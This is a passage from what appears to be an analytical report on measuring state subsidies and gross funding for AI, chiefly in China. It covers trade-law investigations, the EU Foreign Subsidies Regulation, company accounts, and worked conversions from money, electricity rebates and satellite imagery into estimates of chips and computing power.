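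The order may also help the operator borrow more cheaply, but a three-year contract with a private customer would do the same. Only the extra security of having a state customer counts as an advantage, and state customers aren't always reliable. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars, but in February 2026 it moved to stop using the company's models after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military uses.

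The reputation that comes with an early order is the hardest part to value. Investors may pay more for a start-up's shares because a ministry has chosen its model, but many other things also affect the share price. The SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions doesn't include endorsements, and gross state funding includes only what the ministry pays. If a ministry's 20 million yuan order helps a start-up raise 500 million from private investors, the 500 million counts as private investment.

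## When governments and firms withhold information

Chinese cities publish their voucher rules and many tender results, but banks don't publish loan contracts, and few state funds reveal what they paid for shares. An investigator has to ask the state or the firm for this information, and either may refuse. Trade law has rules for such refusals. Researchers who can't demand answers work from company accounts instead.

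### What states report about themselves

Article 25 of the SCM Agreement requires every WTO member to report its specific subsidies by the end of June each year. A report should give each subsidy's form, purpose and duration, some trade statistics, and either the amount per unit or the total budget.

According to the OECD, 117 WTO members filed no report in 2025, compared with 26 in 1995. Their share of the membership rose from 23 to 70 per cent. Some governments lack the staff, and some were probably just late, since the count dates from October 2025 and many reports arrive after the deadline. New members can explain only part of the rise. The percentages imply that the WTO grew by about 50 members, so even if none of the newcomers filed, the number of other members that didn't file must have risen by about 40.

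The SCM Agreement sets no penalty for failing to report a subsidy. Other members can send written questions, and if that doesn't work they can report it themselves. The United States did so in October 2011, listing about 200 Chinese programmes. China first reported subsidies from its provinces and cities in 2016.

Reports still often leave out local support. The OECD notes that some omit subnational governments because members disagree about what the definition of a subsidy covers. This is a serious omission for AI because Chinese provinces and cities provide the computing vouchers, cheap land and half-price electricity.

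A complete report would still be of little use for compute accounting. A government that accepts that a state-owned bank's cheap loan is a specific subsidy has to report only the interest the firm saves, not the principal. If it considers the bank an ordinary commercial lender, it reports nothing. The duty to report also comes from an agreement about goods, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover support for a developer that sells only services.

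### Questionnaires, visits and Annex V

Investigators in countervailing duty cases have more leverage, because a firm that doesn't answer risks a higher duty on its exports. They send one questionnaire to the firm and another to its government. The European Commission also asks the government to forward questionnaires to banks and input suppliers.

Investigators visit a firm after it has answered their written questions. Annex VI of the SCM Agreement describes the main purpose of these visits as checking the information the firm has already given, and investigators normally tell the firm beforehand what they want to see. They check that a list is complete by comparing it with something the firm can't easily change. If an operator lists loans of 9.2 billion yuan but its audited balance sheet shows borrowings of 10 billion, the list leaves out 800 million. To find out whether a firm ever received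 money from a certain fund, investigators can search its ledgers for payments from that fund.

None of this is available when one government complains about another at the WTO, since the complainant cannot send a questionnaire. Annex V is meant to fill this gap in disputes about harm from subsidies. A representative of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body has 60 days to collect answers from the subsidising government about how much it paid and what the firms sold. If that government doesn't cooperate, the complainant can argue from the best evidence it has, and the panel should draw adverse inferences.

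The European Union asked for this procedure in the Boeing dispute, but it never took place because the United States didn't agree to it. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that the procedure starts automatically once a complainant has asked for it and the WTO has set up a panel. By then the case was over, and the EU had already had to estimate Boeing's military research payments from programme budgets.

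### What may replace a missing fact

Article 12.7 lets an investigator decide a case on the "facts available" when a government or firm withholds necessary information or significantly impedes the investigation. It doesn't specify which facts to use, so if a firm hides its interest rate, an investigator could fill the gap with an industry average or the lowest rate in any file.

In a 2005 dispute over Mexican duties on American rice, the Appellate Body held that the article allows substitutes "solely for the purpose of replacing information that may be missing". It went further in 2014 in US – Carbon Steel (India), a dispute over American duties on Indian hot-rolled steel, ruling that the substitute must be a reasonable replacement for the missing information and that the investigator must choose it by weighing the evidence on file. The investigator may consider a refusal to provide information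 when drawing conclusions, but may not pick a fact merely because it hurts the firm. India's challenge to the American law itself failed because the law left the US Commerce Department room to comply.

Suppose a data centre operator won't reveal the rate on a 10 billion yuan loan, and the benchmark is 4.5 per cent. The file contains three candidates:

| Substitute for the hidden rate | Rate | Subsidy amount per year |
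|---|---|---|
| The operator's average borrowing cost, from its accounts | 3.1% | 140 million yuan |
| A loan from the same bank to a similar operator | 2.6% | 190 million yuan |
| An interest-free loan to a shipyard in an older case | 0% | 450 million yuan |

An investigator could defend 3.1 or 2.6 per cent. Nothing connects the shipyard's loan to the operator, so using it would be a penalty.

Refusing to answer can be evidence of a high subsidy. Suppose four operators have true subsidy rates of 2, 5, 8 and 30 per cent, and the investigator assigns any operator that refuses to answer the average rate of those that cooperate. The most heavily subsidised operator refuses and is assigned 5 per cent. An operator with a low rate would want to prove it, so a refusal suggests a high rate. An adverse inference may therefore be more accurate than an average. Refusal is weaker evidence if firms have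 other reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets.

In DS437, China challenged more than 40 findings that Commerce had based on adverse facts. The panel rejected all of these challenges. The Appellate Body reversed that decision in 2014 because the panel hadn't properly examined whether the findings rested on facts in the files. It didn't decide that question itself.

Canada won a clearer ruling in a dispute over glossy magazine paper. When Commerce officials discovered unreported government assistance during a visit, the department treated it as a subsidy without first establishing that it met the test for one. A panel found this unlawful in 2018, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2020.

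American law, by contrast, has allowed the Commerce Department since 2015 to apply the highest suitable rate it has on file to a firm that doesn't cooperate. Commerce doesn't have to estimate what the rate would have been if the firm had answered. An outsider who finds a very high American duty should check how much of it comes from this rule.

### SAIC and the Chinese government

The European Commission used facts available against both the Chinese government and SAIC in the electric car case. It considered the government's replies about banks and battery suppliers inadequate, which helped it conclude that private battery makers were acting for the state.

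SAIC answered only some of the Commission's requests, so the Commission used Geely's purchases to calculate SAIC's battery subsidy. SAIC complained in July 2024 that the requests covered sensitive commercial information, including the chemical formulas of its batteries. Companies that did not cooperate at all received the same 35.3 per cent rate as SAIC, the highest in the sample.

SAIC's duty is 35.3 per cent and Geely's is 18.8 per cent, which makes SAIC look far more subsidised. The totals don't show how much of the 16.5-point gap reflects money SAIC received and how much reflects questions it didn't answer.

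Chinese banks have been reluctant to give the Commission information for over a decade. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), a commentary on Chinese policy, lists cases on coated paper, solar panels, hot-rolled steel and glass fibre fabrics. In the 2017 steel case, state-owned banks cited confidentiality rules and withheld loan approvals and risk assessments, and the Commission treated the loans as subsidised. The EU's General Court backed the Commission in the glass fibre case in 2023. Geopolitechs concludes that the Commission assumes the worst when a firm refuses to cooperate. That is too strong for SAIC's batteries, where the Commission filled the gap with the price a real competitor had paid. It better describes one long-running American practice.

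### The loans nobody could find

The Export-Import Bank of China, a state-owned bank, runs an Export Buyer's Credit Program that lends money to foreign companies to buy Chinese goods. Commerce wanted to know whether the American customers of Chinese exporters had used the program. In many cases, the exporters produced signed statements from their customers saying they hadn't.

Commerce wasn't satisfied, because it believed that China had changed the programme's rules in 2013 so that other banks could pass the loans on. It asked for the new rules and the names of the banks, but China refused to provide them. Commerce argued that it couldn't recognise such a loan in a customer's books without the names, concluded that the customers had used the programme, and typically added 10.54 per cent to the duty. The figure came from an earlier case about policy loans to makers of coated paper.

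Since 2018 the US Court of International Trade has repeatedly sent these findings back to Commerce. The missing documents concerned how the bank ran the programme, but Commerce had to determine whether particular customers had borrowed under it, and the exporters had supplied evidence on that. The court required Commerce to explain why it couldn't check the customers' own records. In several cases Commerce then removed the rate under protest, and it later began questioning customers directly.

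Commerce's concern was reasonable, because a loan made through an ordinary commercial bank looks like any other loan. But a customer has a limited number of lenders, and an official can check each one. For an exporter that sells 50 million dollars' worth of goods a year to the United States, a rate of 10.54 per cent costs its customers about 5.3 million dollars. If the customers behind 90 per cent of those sales show from their records that they have no such loans, a fairer method would apply the rate only to the remaining sales. The overall rate would then fall to about 1.05 per cent, or 527,000 dollars.

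In the wood mouldings case, Commerce valued actual policy loans to a producer at 0.46 per cent of sales. The 10.54 per cent rate is 23 times as high, for loans that may not exist, and would badly distort any estimate of Chinese support that used American duties as data. It also isn't based on a loan principal, so it can't be used to calculate gross state funding.

### Reading company accounts

The OECD avoids the problem of refusals to provide information by starting its estimates from company accounts. The estimates make up a database called MAGIC (Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations), which also includes support from cities and provinces. The OECD (2026) made a version public in June 2026, after nearly a decade of work.

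The database covers 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups from 2005 to 2024, in 15 sectors: aerospace and defence, aluminium, cars, cement, chemicals, fertilisers, glass, heavy machinery, rolling stock, semiconductors, shipbuilding, solar panels, steel, telecoms equipment and wind turbines. For each group, the OECD adds up government grants, corporate income tax concessions and below-market borrowing, which it estimates from the group's interest costs.

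The total for 2024 was 108 billion dollars, or 94 billion at 2015 prices, which was 1.3 per cent of the firms' revenue. The dollar total peaked in 2023. The ratio to revenue was higher only in 2009, when a 15 per cent fall in sales inflated it. Chipmakers received more subsidies in 2024 than the year before, but their ratio fell slightly because their sales rose by 30 per cent. A ratio to revenue could hide growing support in any industry that expands as fast as AI.

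Relative to revenue, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much in subsidies as firms based in OECD countries, depending on the region, and the gap was wide in semiconductors. Subsidies to Chinese chipmakers reached nearly 10 per cent of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run world average of just over 2 per cent. The OECD assigns firms to countries mainly by headquarters, so some of the support it records for Western companies came from China.

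The OECD also links subsidies to about 22 per cent of the market share that growing firms gained, and to 60 per cent for Chinese firms. The dispute over China's prime rate affects these results too.

AI developers are largely missing from MAGIC because the database covers manufacturers. A maker of AI chips may fall under semiconductors, and Huawei's main business falls under telecoms equipment, but no sector covers companies that train models or rent out servers. The database also leaves out state share purchases, cheap land, cheap electricity and cheap computing time. The public version gives totals by year, sector, type of subsidy and region, so readers cannot look up individual companies.

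An analyst can still apply the method by hand to an AI developer that publishes accounts. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu do, and so do Zhipu and MiniMax, two model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is private and does not publish accounts.

Grants are the easiest item to find, but accounting rules can make them look too small. When a city gives a developer money for servers, the company usually records it as income gradually, over the life of the servers. If the grant is 500 million yuan and the servers last five years, the income statement shows 100 million a year. The full sum appears in the cash flow statement or in the balance of deferred income. An analyst measuring gross state funding needs to count the full 500 million in the year it arrived.

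### Shrinking disclosure in China

Company accounts are useful evidence only while companies publish them in detail. The OECD reports that many Chinese firms used to itemise their government grants and now give one total under "other income". For example, a developer might once have listed 500 million yuan from a city for chips, 300 million in refunds of value-added tax on software, and 100 million in small awards, but now report only the total of 900 million. An analyst could no longer tell that 500 million was for chips, or check whether the money already appears in the city's budget.

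Since the early 2020s, the Chinese state-owned aircraft makers COMAC and AVIC and the state-owned missile maker CASIC have not put their financial statements online. The OECD therefore has no 2024 estimate for Chinese aerospace. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese data services such as Wind had also cut foreign clients' access to some company records.

Italy has required companies since 2017 to publish the subsidies they receive from Italian authorities, and in 2021 the American accounting standards body told companies to describe government assistance in the notes to their accounts. By contrast, several large Russian manufacturers stopped publishing their financial statements after the invasion of Ukraine, citing a 2023 law.

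In China's AI sector, the state-controlled telecom operators are listed companies and still publish financial reports. City-owned companies that build computing centres often sell bonds, and their bond documents also contain accounts. Unlisted developers and state funds with no outside investors to inform are the hardest to follow.

### The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The European Union has a newer instrument that fits AI better than countervailing duties do. Its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, lets the European Commission act against subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition inside the EU. It covers services as well as goods, and companies have to report before a large deal goes ahead. The thresholds, set out in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), are:

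| Event | Size of the deal | Money from non-EU states in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, takeover or joint venture | EU turnover of at least €500 million for the target, the joint venture or one of the merging firms | More than €50 million for all parties together |
| Public tender | Contract of at least €250 million, with a €125 million threshold for tenders in lots | At least €4 million from one country for the bidder with its main subcontractors and suppliers |
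| Anything else | No threshold, because the Commission opens the case itself | No threshold |

Companies report "foreign financial contributions", which include loans, share purchases, guarantees, tax relief and contracts, whether or not the terms were generous. If a Chinese cloud company borrows 60 million euros from a state-owned bank at the market rate and then buys a large European competitor, the subsidy is zero, but the loan takes the company over the 50 million euro threshold. The filings therefore come much closer to measuring gross state funding than anything a countervailing duty case produces.

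Company filings to the Commission don't give a full count of state support. They cover only the previous three years, so a loan from 2021 wouldn't appear in a 2026 filing even if the company still owed all of it. The form exempts ordinary trade with state bodies at market prices, but not loans. The filings are also confidential, so researchers outside the Commission can't add them up.

The Lisbon metro case shows how far apart the gross and net figures can be. A consortium bidding to build a new line planned to buy trams from a subsidiary of CRRC, China's state-owned train maker. White & Case's *Foreign Subsidies Regulation Quarterly (FSRQ) Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, puts the Chinese support at 36 billion euros in public contracts and 471 million in subsidies, plus a tax benefit. The contracts are worth 76 times as much as the subsidies, but most of the contract money presumably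 paid for trains, and only the part above a competitive price is a subsidy. The Commission couldn't get all the evidence it wanted, so it based its decision on the information it had. In April 2026 it accepted the consortium's offer to replace CRRC with a Polish supplier.

The nine in-depth cases in the Commission's July 2026 review involve trains, solar parks, wind turbines, security scanners, telecoms, chemicals and electronics shops, and none concerns AI or data centres. The closest thing to a computing case is a French tender for computers and workstations, in which a bidder didn't complete its filing within the ten working days the Commission allowed. The Commission declared the bid irregular in March 2025, and the French buyer rejected it.

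There are no AI cases partly because of how state money reaches AI. A Gulf fund that takes a small stake in a developer doesn't gain control, and a company that builds a new data centre in Spain isn't merging with another company, so neither has a merger to notify. Young developers also rarely reach the notification threshold of 500 million euros in EU turnover. The Commission could still open a case itself, but these cases are slow enough that an AI chip can lose much of its value during the preliminary phase. That phase lasted 18 months or more in the investigations of the scanner maker Nuctech and the wind turbine maker Goldwind, according to *Three years of FSR enforcement* (2026), a review by the Dutch law firm Houthoff.

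The Commission's January 2026 guidelines help a little. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Commission Publishes its Guidelines on the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* (2026), they explain when a subsidy distorts competition, how the Commission weighs its good effects against its bad ones, and when the Commission may demand a filing for a deal below the thresholds. The Commission could use that last power when a state-backed buyer takes over a small AI developer. By the end of May 2026, it hadn't used the power for any merger and had used it once for public tenders, over Croatian motorways.

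Firms don't always file when they should. The European Commission found that the share of large public tenders with at least one filing rose from 40 to 70 per cent in the first two years, then fell to 45 per cent in late 2025. The Commission also plans to raise the reporting thresholds for contributions in mergers and exempt more contributions that are unlikely to distort competition, according to its *Questions and answers on the findings of the first review*. It wants to adopt these changes in 2027. They would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but would also remove some of the gross figures that make the filings unusual.

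### China's orders not to answer

The Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its turnover for withholding information. In July 2026 it took the first formal step against the shopping platform Temu for failing to cooperate with an inspection, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its hardest confrontation has been with Nuctech, whose Polish and Dutch offices it searched in April 2024.

The Commission wanted data that Nuctech kept in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese laws on data protection and state secrets, and asked the EU's courts to suspend the demand. The courts refused, reasoning that otherwise a company under foreign control could gain an advantage by storing its files abroad. The main case was still pending in July 2026. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1987, when it held that a French law against giving documents to foreign litigants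 didn't bar American judges from ordering the aircraft maker Aérospatiale to hand them over.

The Commission also asked Chinese banks about Nuctech's financing. On 15 May 2026 China's justice ministry declared the EU's measures "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" and forbade any organisation or individual to carry them out or help with them. It relied on a regulation that had taken effect only in April. China's commerce ministry complained that the EU had compelled banks to hand over large amounts of information unrelated to the investigation. It accused the EU of abusing its Foreign Subsidies Regulation to suppress Chinese companies, and called for talks. In January 2025 the ministry had already found that the EU's practices were a barrier to trade and investment.

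China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports that the justice ministry issued a similar order on 19 August over the online retailer JD.com's purchase of Ceconomy, a German electronics chain. The Commission had sent JD.com its formal objections four weeks earlier, so it may already have had most of its evidence. It approved the purchase with conditions on 3 November. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com’s takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that cheap finance, tax incentives and grants had helped to build JD.com's logistics and technology. JD.com must offer those services to other retailers for ten years on the same terms it gives Ceconomy.

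That is the closest the Commission has come to tracing state money into a company's computing systems, and it imposed the condition without having to value those systems. A case against a Chinese AI developer would depend on the same kind of bank records. If Beijing issued another order, developers would have to stay silent whether they had received billions in cheap loans or none, so the Commission could no longer treat silence as a sign of a large subsidy.

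## From state support to total investment and computing power

To calculate a subsidy, investigators have to collect figures on loans, land plots and purchases. Some of those figures are more useful for counting AI chips than the size of the subsidy.

| Channel | What the trade method yields | Do the records also show gross state funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Interest saved per year | Yes, as the outstanding principal |
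| Guarantees | Interest saved, minus the fee | Not unless the state has had to pay, but they show the private loan |
| Equity | Overpayment for the shares, or the whole investment if the firm was unequityworthy | Yes, as the price times the number of shares |
| Grants and vouchers | The full payment | Yes, the two are equal |
| Land | Benchmark price minus price paid | No, but they show the plot's size and location |
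| Electricity | Discount per kilowatt-hour times consumption | Only if the state pays a rebate, but they show consumption |
| Tax relief | Tax not collected | No, but a sales tax exemption shows what the firm spent on servers |
| Chips | Benchmark price minus price paid, times quantity | No, but they show how many chips the firm bought |
| Contracts | Overpayment | Yes, as the contract payments |

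Where the answer is no, the records still contain a physical quantity, such as a number of chips or kilowatt-hours. Someone counting computing power might prefer that to a sum of money, which would first have to be converted into chips.

Outsiders rarely see the records, though, and the size of a loan is hard to estimate from the published subsidy. If Geely paid 2.6 per cent interest, its loan subsidy of 0.77 per cent of sales could mean loans worth 18 per cent of a year's sales with a benchmark interest rate of 7 per cent, or 128 per cent with a benchmark of 3.2 per cent.

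### Why national totals don't isolate AI

An analyst without company records might start from a national total for state support and take AI's share. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that China's support for favoured sectors costs the equivalent of about 4 per cent of GDP a year. Their figure covers cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. On a GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan, it comes to about 5.6 trillion yuan.

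AI would get 56 billion yuan a year if its share were 1 per cent, and 280 billion if it were 5 per cent. The estimate offers no basis for choosing between these figures. It is based on the financial reports of listed firms and on the land registry, and a land sale to Alibaba could be for a warehouse or a data centre. DeepSeek and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, aren't listed.

The analyst also can't assume that Beijing's preference for AI gives it more than its share of state support. Rhodium Group found that companies in the sectors of Made in China 2025, a national plan for advanced industries, have received about as much support in recent years as other companies. In 2020 more than 98 per cent of companies listed on mainland exchanges received some subsidy. Most of the money comes from lower levels of government. Of the grants that the train maker CRRC disclosed in 2022, the central government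 gave 3 per cent, provinces another 3 per cent, and cities and counties the rest. Rhodium Group considers cheap inputs the hardest form of support to measure, and for AI these include electricity, chips and computing time.

The totals depend heavily on method. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, first estimated China's 2019 industrial policy spending at about 1.7 per cent of GDP. According to The Wire China, Scott Kennedy of CSIS then changed some assumptions and got 4.9 per cent. BOFIT's *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026) cautions against comparing the IMF's figure with the OECD's, which is a share of company sales and leaves out land.

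Even a perfect estimate of AI's share of the IMF figure would give the subsidy amount for AI, not gross state funding, because the IMF counts only the benefit borrowers get from cheap credit, not the full loans.

### From money to chips

Suppose instead that an analyst has identified the money behind one Chinese AI programme. State banks have lent it 20 billion yuan, state funds have bought 10 billion of new shares, and private investors have put in somewhere between 30 and 60 billion. The total is 60 to 90 billion yuan. If the programme spends 50 to 65 per cent of that on AI chips, and a chip costs between 80,000 and 150,000 yuan, then

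number of chips = total investment × share spent on chips ÷ price per chip

gives 60 billion × 0.50 ÷ 150,000 = 200,000 chips at the low end and 90 billion × 0.65 ÷ 80,000 = about 731,000 at the high end.

The subsidy on the loans is a separate calculation. At 2.6 per cent interest, it is 120 million yuan a year against a benchmark of 3.2 per cent and 880 million against one of 7 per cent. Economists may dispute the benchmark, as they do China's prime rate, but their choice doesn't affect the number of chips. Counting only the state's 30 billion would be a worse mistake than choosing the wrong benchmark, because it would miss between half and two-thirds of the chips.

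The chip price is the easiest assumption to improve. The research group Epoch AI considers about 20,000 dollars a reasonable price for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and DeepSeek is reportedly paying 16,000. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, those prices are about 136,000 and 109,000 yuan. Epoch AI estimates the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly 40,000 dollars, or 272,000 yuan.

| Price per chip | Fewest chips | Most chips |
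|---|---|---|
| 80,000 to 150,000 yuan (assumed) | 200,000 | 731,000 |
| 109,000 to 136,000 yuan (Ascend 950DT) | 221,000 | 537,000 |
| 272,000 yuan (B300) | 110,000 | 215,000 |

The programme gets fewer chips if it buys from Nvidia, but each is much faster. In 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, a B300 can perform 6.75 times as many operations per second as the Huawei chip, so a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much calculation. An analyst who knew the budget exactly but not the chip could therefore misjudge the computing power by a factor of three. Memory speed matters more for some kinds of work, and a dollar buys the same amount of it with either chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price.

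The share spent on chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia whose next building should hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips and add 5.1 billion dollars to the site's cost. At 20,000 dollars each, the chips would account for only 30 per cent of that. With that share, the programme in the example would get between 132,000 and 248,000 chips. But Epoch AI's cost estimate is about 38 million dollars per megawatt at every stage of construction, so it looks like a standard rate applied to the power estimate. Such a rate would probably overstate the cost of a site filled with cheap chips that use a lot of power. The true share may well lie between 30 and 65 per cent.

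The supply of chips also limits how much computing power a country can buy. Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that China was considering spending about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with bank loans and private capital on top. The plan was at an early stage. If China spent 400 billion yuan a year and half to two-thirds of it went on Ascend 950DTs, it would need roughly 1.5 to 2.4 million of these chips a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Other Chinese chipmakers and imports add to the supply, but private companies want the same chips. When a country is short of chips, converting its spending into computing power therefore gives an upper limit on what it can obtain.

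### From a power rebate to a site

An analyst can also start from a small subsidy. Suppose a province's accounts record a rebate of 175 million yuan a year to one data centre, at 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Then

average power = rebate ÷ (rate per kilowatt-hour × 8,760 hours)

which comes to 875 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 100 megawatts. If each chip needs 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of everything else on the site, the data centre runs between 67,000 and 100,000 chips.

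This calculation doesn't use a market benchmark, because the province set the rate of 0.2 yuan. The answer is less certain if the analyst knows the total but not the rate. Rhodium Group reports that favoured data centres have paid 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour or less, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for ordinary industry, so the discount could be 0.25 to 0.45 yuan.

The figure for power per chip was also too low. Epoch AI's estimates for the next Horinger building imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip for the servers alone. If a fifth of the site's electricity goes to cooling and losses, each chip needs 2.2 kilowatts.

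| Step | Assumed values | Sourced values |
|---|---|---|
| Rebate per kilowatt-hour | 0.2 yuan | 0.25 to 0.45 yuan |
| Average power | 100 MW | 44 to 80 MW |
| Power per chip, whole site | 1 to 1.5 kW | 2.2 kW |
| Chips | 67,000 to 100,000 | 20,000 to 36,000 |

The better numbers cut the estimate by about two-thirds, which is a reason to distrust any conversion based on round figures. An analyst also needs to know whose chips the site uses. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Huawei's leading server system in 2025 needed 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. A 100-megawatt site with Huawei's system therefore provides as much computing power as a 40-megawatt site with Nvidia's. In the provinces that offered half-price electricity, only data centres with Chinese chips qualified, so an analyst can infer that a site receiving the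 discount uses them.

An estimate based on an electricity rebate would understate the number of chips in a data centre where half the servers were switched off, because the rebate depends on how much electricity the site used. It might still be a fair guide to how much computing took place.

Horinger allows a rough check in the other direction. Epoch AI puts the power of the servers there at 170 megawatts, which would mean about 212 megawatts for the whole site. A discount of 0.25 to 0.45 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save the site 465 to 838 million yuan a year at full load. It isn't public whether Huawei gets such a discount there, but a rebate that large should be easy to find in the provincial budget if the province publishes the item.

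### Counting buildings and chips directly

Satellite images show the Horinger site more directly than subsidy figures do. Epoch AI tracked the installation of cooling equipment, because AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones. It judged that a building was running when images showed colour smears from spinning fans, and also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. The first building was operating by June 2025, with 42 megawatts of server power. By August 2026 the site had reached 170 megawatts.

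To compare sites that use different chips, Epoch AI converts the chips into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so an Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

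The images don't show what is in the racks. Epoch AI inferred the chip models from company disclosures and from what Huawei had available. For the next building, it multiplied the reported capacity of 100,000 chips by the surrounding district's 76 per cent occupancy rate. If every rack were full, the building would hold almost a third more chips than this estimate.

Counting chips as they leave the factory avoids some of this guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. For 2026, Epoch based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could get, since each chip needs a fixed amount and memory is the scarcest component. It arrived at 1.5 million chips, of which 750,000 use a slower memory that China can make in quantity, 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 320,000 are the 950DT. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the same total from Huawei's own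 plans. The 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips.

Smuggled chips are the largest omission from these counts. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations that together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025. The total would be about 375,000 if these cases made up 80 per cent of all smuggling, and 3 million if they made up 10 per cent. After allowing for false allegations and adding evidence from China's grey market, Epoch AI estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

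One of these cases is a small example of compute accounting. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find about 86,000 at its data centres. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Customs records show a similar gap. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars' worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded 0.6 billion dollars' worth leaving for China.

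Company filings give figures for total investment. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75 per cent to 67.7 billion yuan in the April–June quarter of 2026, according to Lee in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. BOFIT gives 53 billion yuan for Tencent in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as before. ByteDance doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders rely on press reports. In *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*, Malik (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026.

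American filings are more detailed, but a large figure in one can be misread. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 895 billion dollars of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments cover many years, so dividing the total by the price of a chip would count chips that don't exist yet. Anthropic has rented most of its computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon, whose capital spending includes the servers they buy to meet those contracts. Adding Anthropic's commitments to that spending would count the same chips twice.

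### How much China invests in AI

Several banks and research firms have estimated Chinese AI investment. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence, and Lee cites the investment firm Capital Group. *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reports an estimate from the bank UBS, and *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (Fintech News Hong Kong, 2025) reports one from Bank of America.

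| Estimate | Year | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 2025 | Major cloud companies | Under $40 billion | At least $350 billion |
| UBS | 2025 | Leading internet companies | $57 billion | About ten times as much |
| Capital Group | 2025 | Major technology companies | $57 billion | $425 billion |
| Bank of America | 2025 | AI spending by companies and government | $84–98 billion | Not given |
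| Capital Group | 2026 | Major technology companies | $118 billion | $791 billion |

The Chinese figures for 2025 differ by a factor of about two and a half. Much of the difference comes from which spenders they count. Of the four, only Bank of America's figure includes the state. Tech Wire Asia reports that the bank expected the government to supply up to 400 billion yuan of the 600 to 700 billion total. This is the closest figure to a national total for gross state funding of AI, but it is a mid-year forecast and gives only an upper limit. The company figures can overstate AI investment because they can include warehouses and offices.

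Some forecasts also now look too low. Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) was more optimistic. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 121 billion yuan, or 18 billion dollars, in the second quarter. At that pace the two companies would spend over 70 billion dollars in a year, so Capital Group's forecast of 118 billion for the whole group looks more plausible than either.

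Venture investment is another measure. Lee quotes Stanford University's figures for private AI investment in 2025, which were 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China. The American lead is 23 to 1 on that measure and about 7.5 to 1 on Capital Group's. The Stanford figures mostly leave out what companies like Alibaba spend from their own profits, and would make China's AI effort look about a third as large, relative to America's, as Capital Group's figures do.

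Government money is a very small part of AI investment in the United States. Lee cites a Brookings Institution count of about 7.2 billion dollars in federal AI contracts up to March 2026, less than 1 per cent of the 791 billion dollars that the big technology companies expect to spend this year. A Chinese analyst who used trade methods to measure American AI would find Virginia's sales tax exemption and some defence contracts, but would miss nearly all of the investment.

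Private spending figures can also overstate domestic investment, because companies build abroad. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for this. The bank started with companies' capital spending, subtracted what they had spent in 2022 on the assumption that the increase since then went to AI, removed leases where it could, and used announced projects to work out where the money went. It arrived at 581 billion dollars of AI investment inside the United States, about 200 billion less than the usual figure for the largest American cloud companies. Two further estimates, one from the profits of AI suppliers and one from trade and other official data, were both just under 600 billion. Making three similar estimates for China would be more useful than finding a better interest rate benchmark.

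### How much computing power China has

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports China's official figure for its computing power, which was 788 exaflops in June 2025, or 788 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10^15 of these operations per second, so the total is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents.

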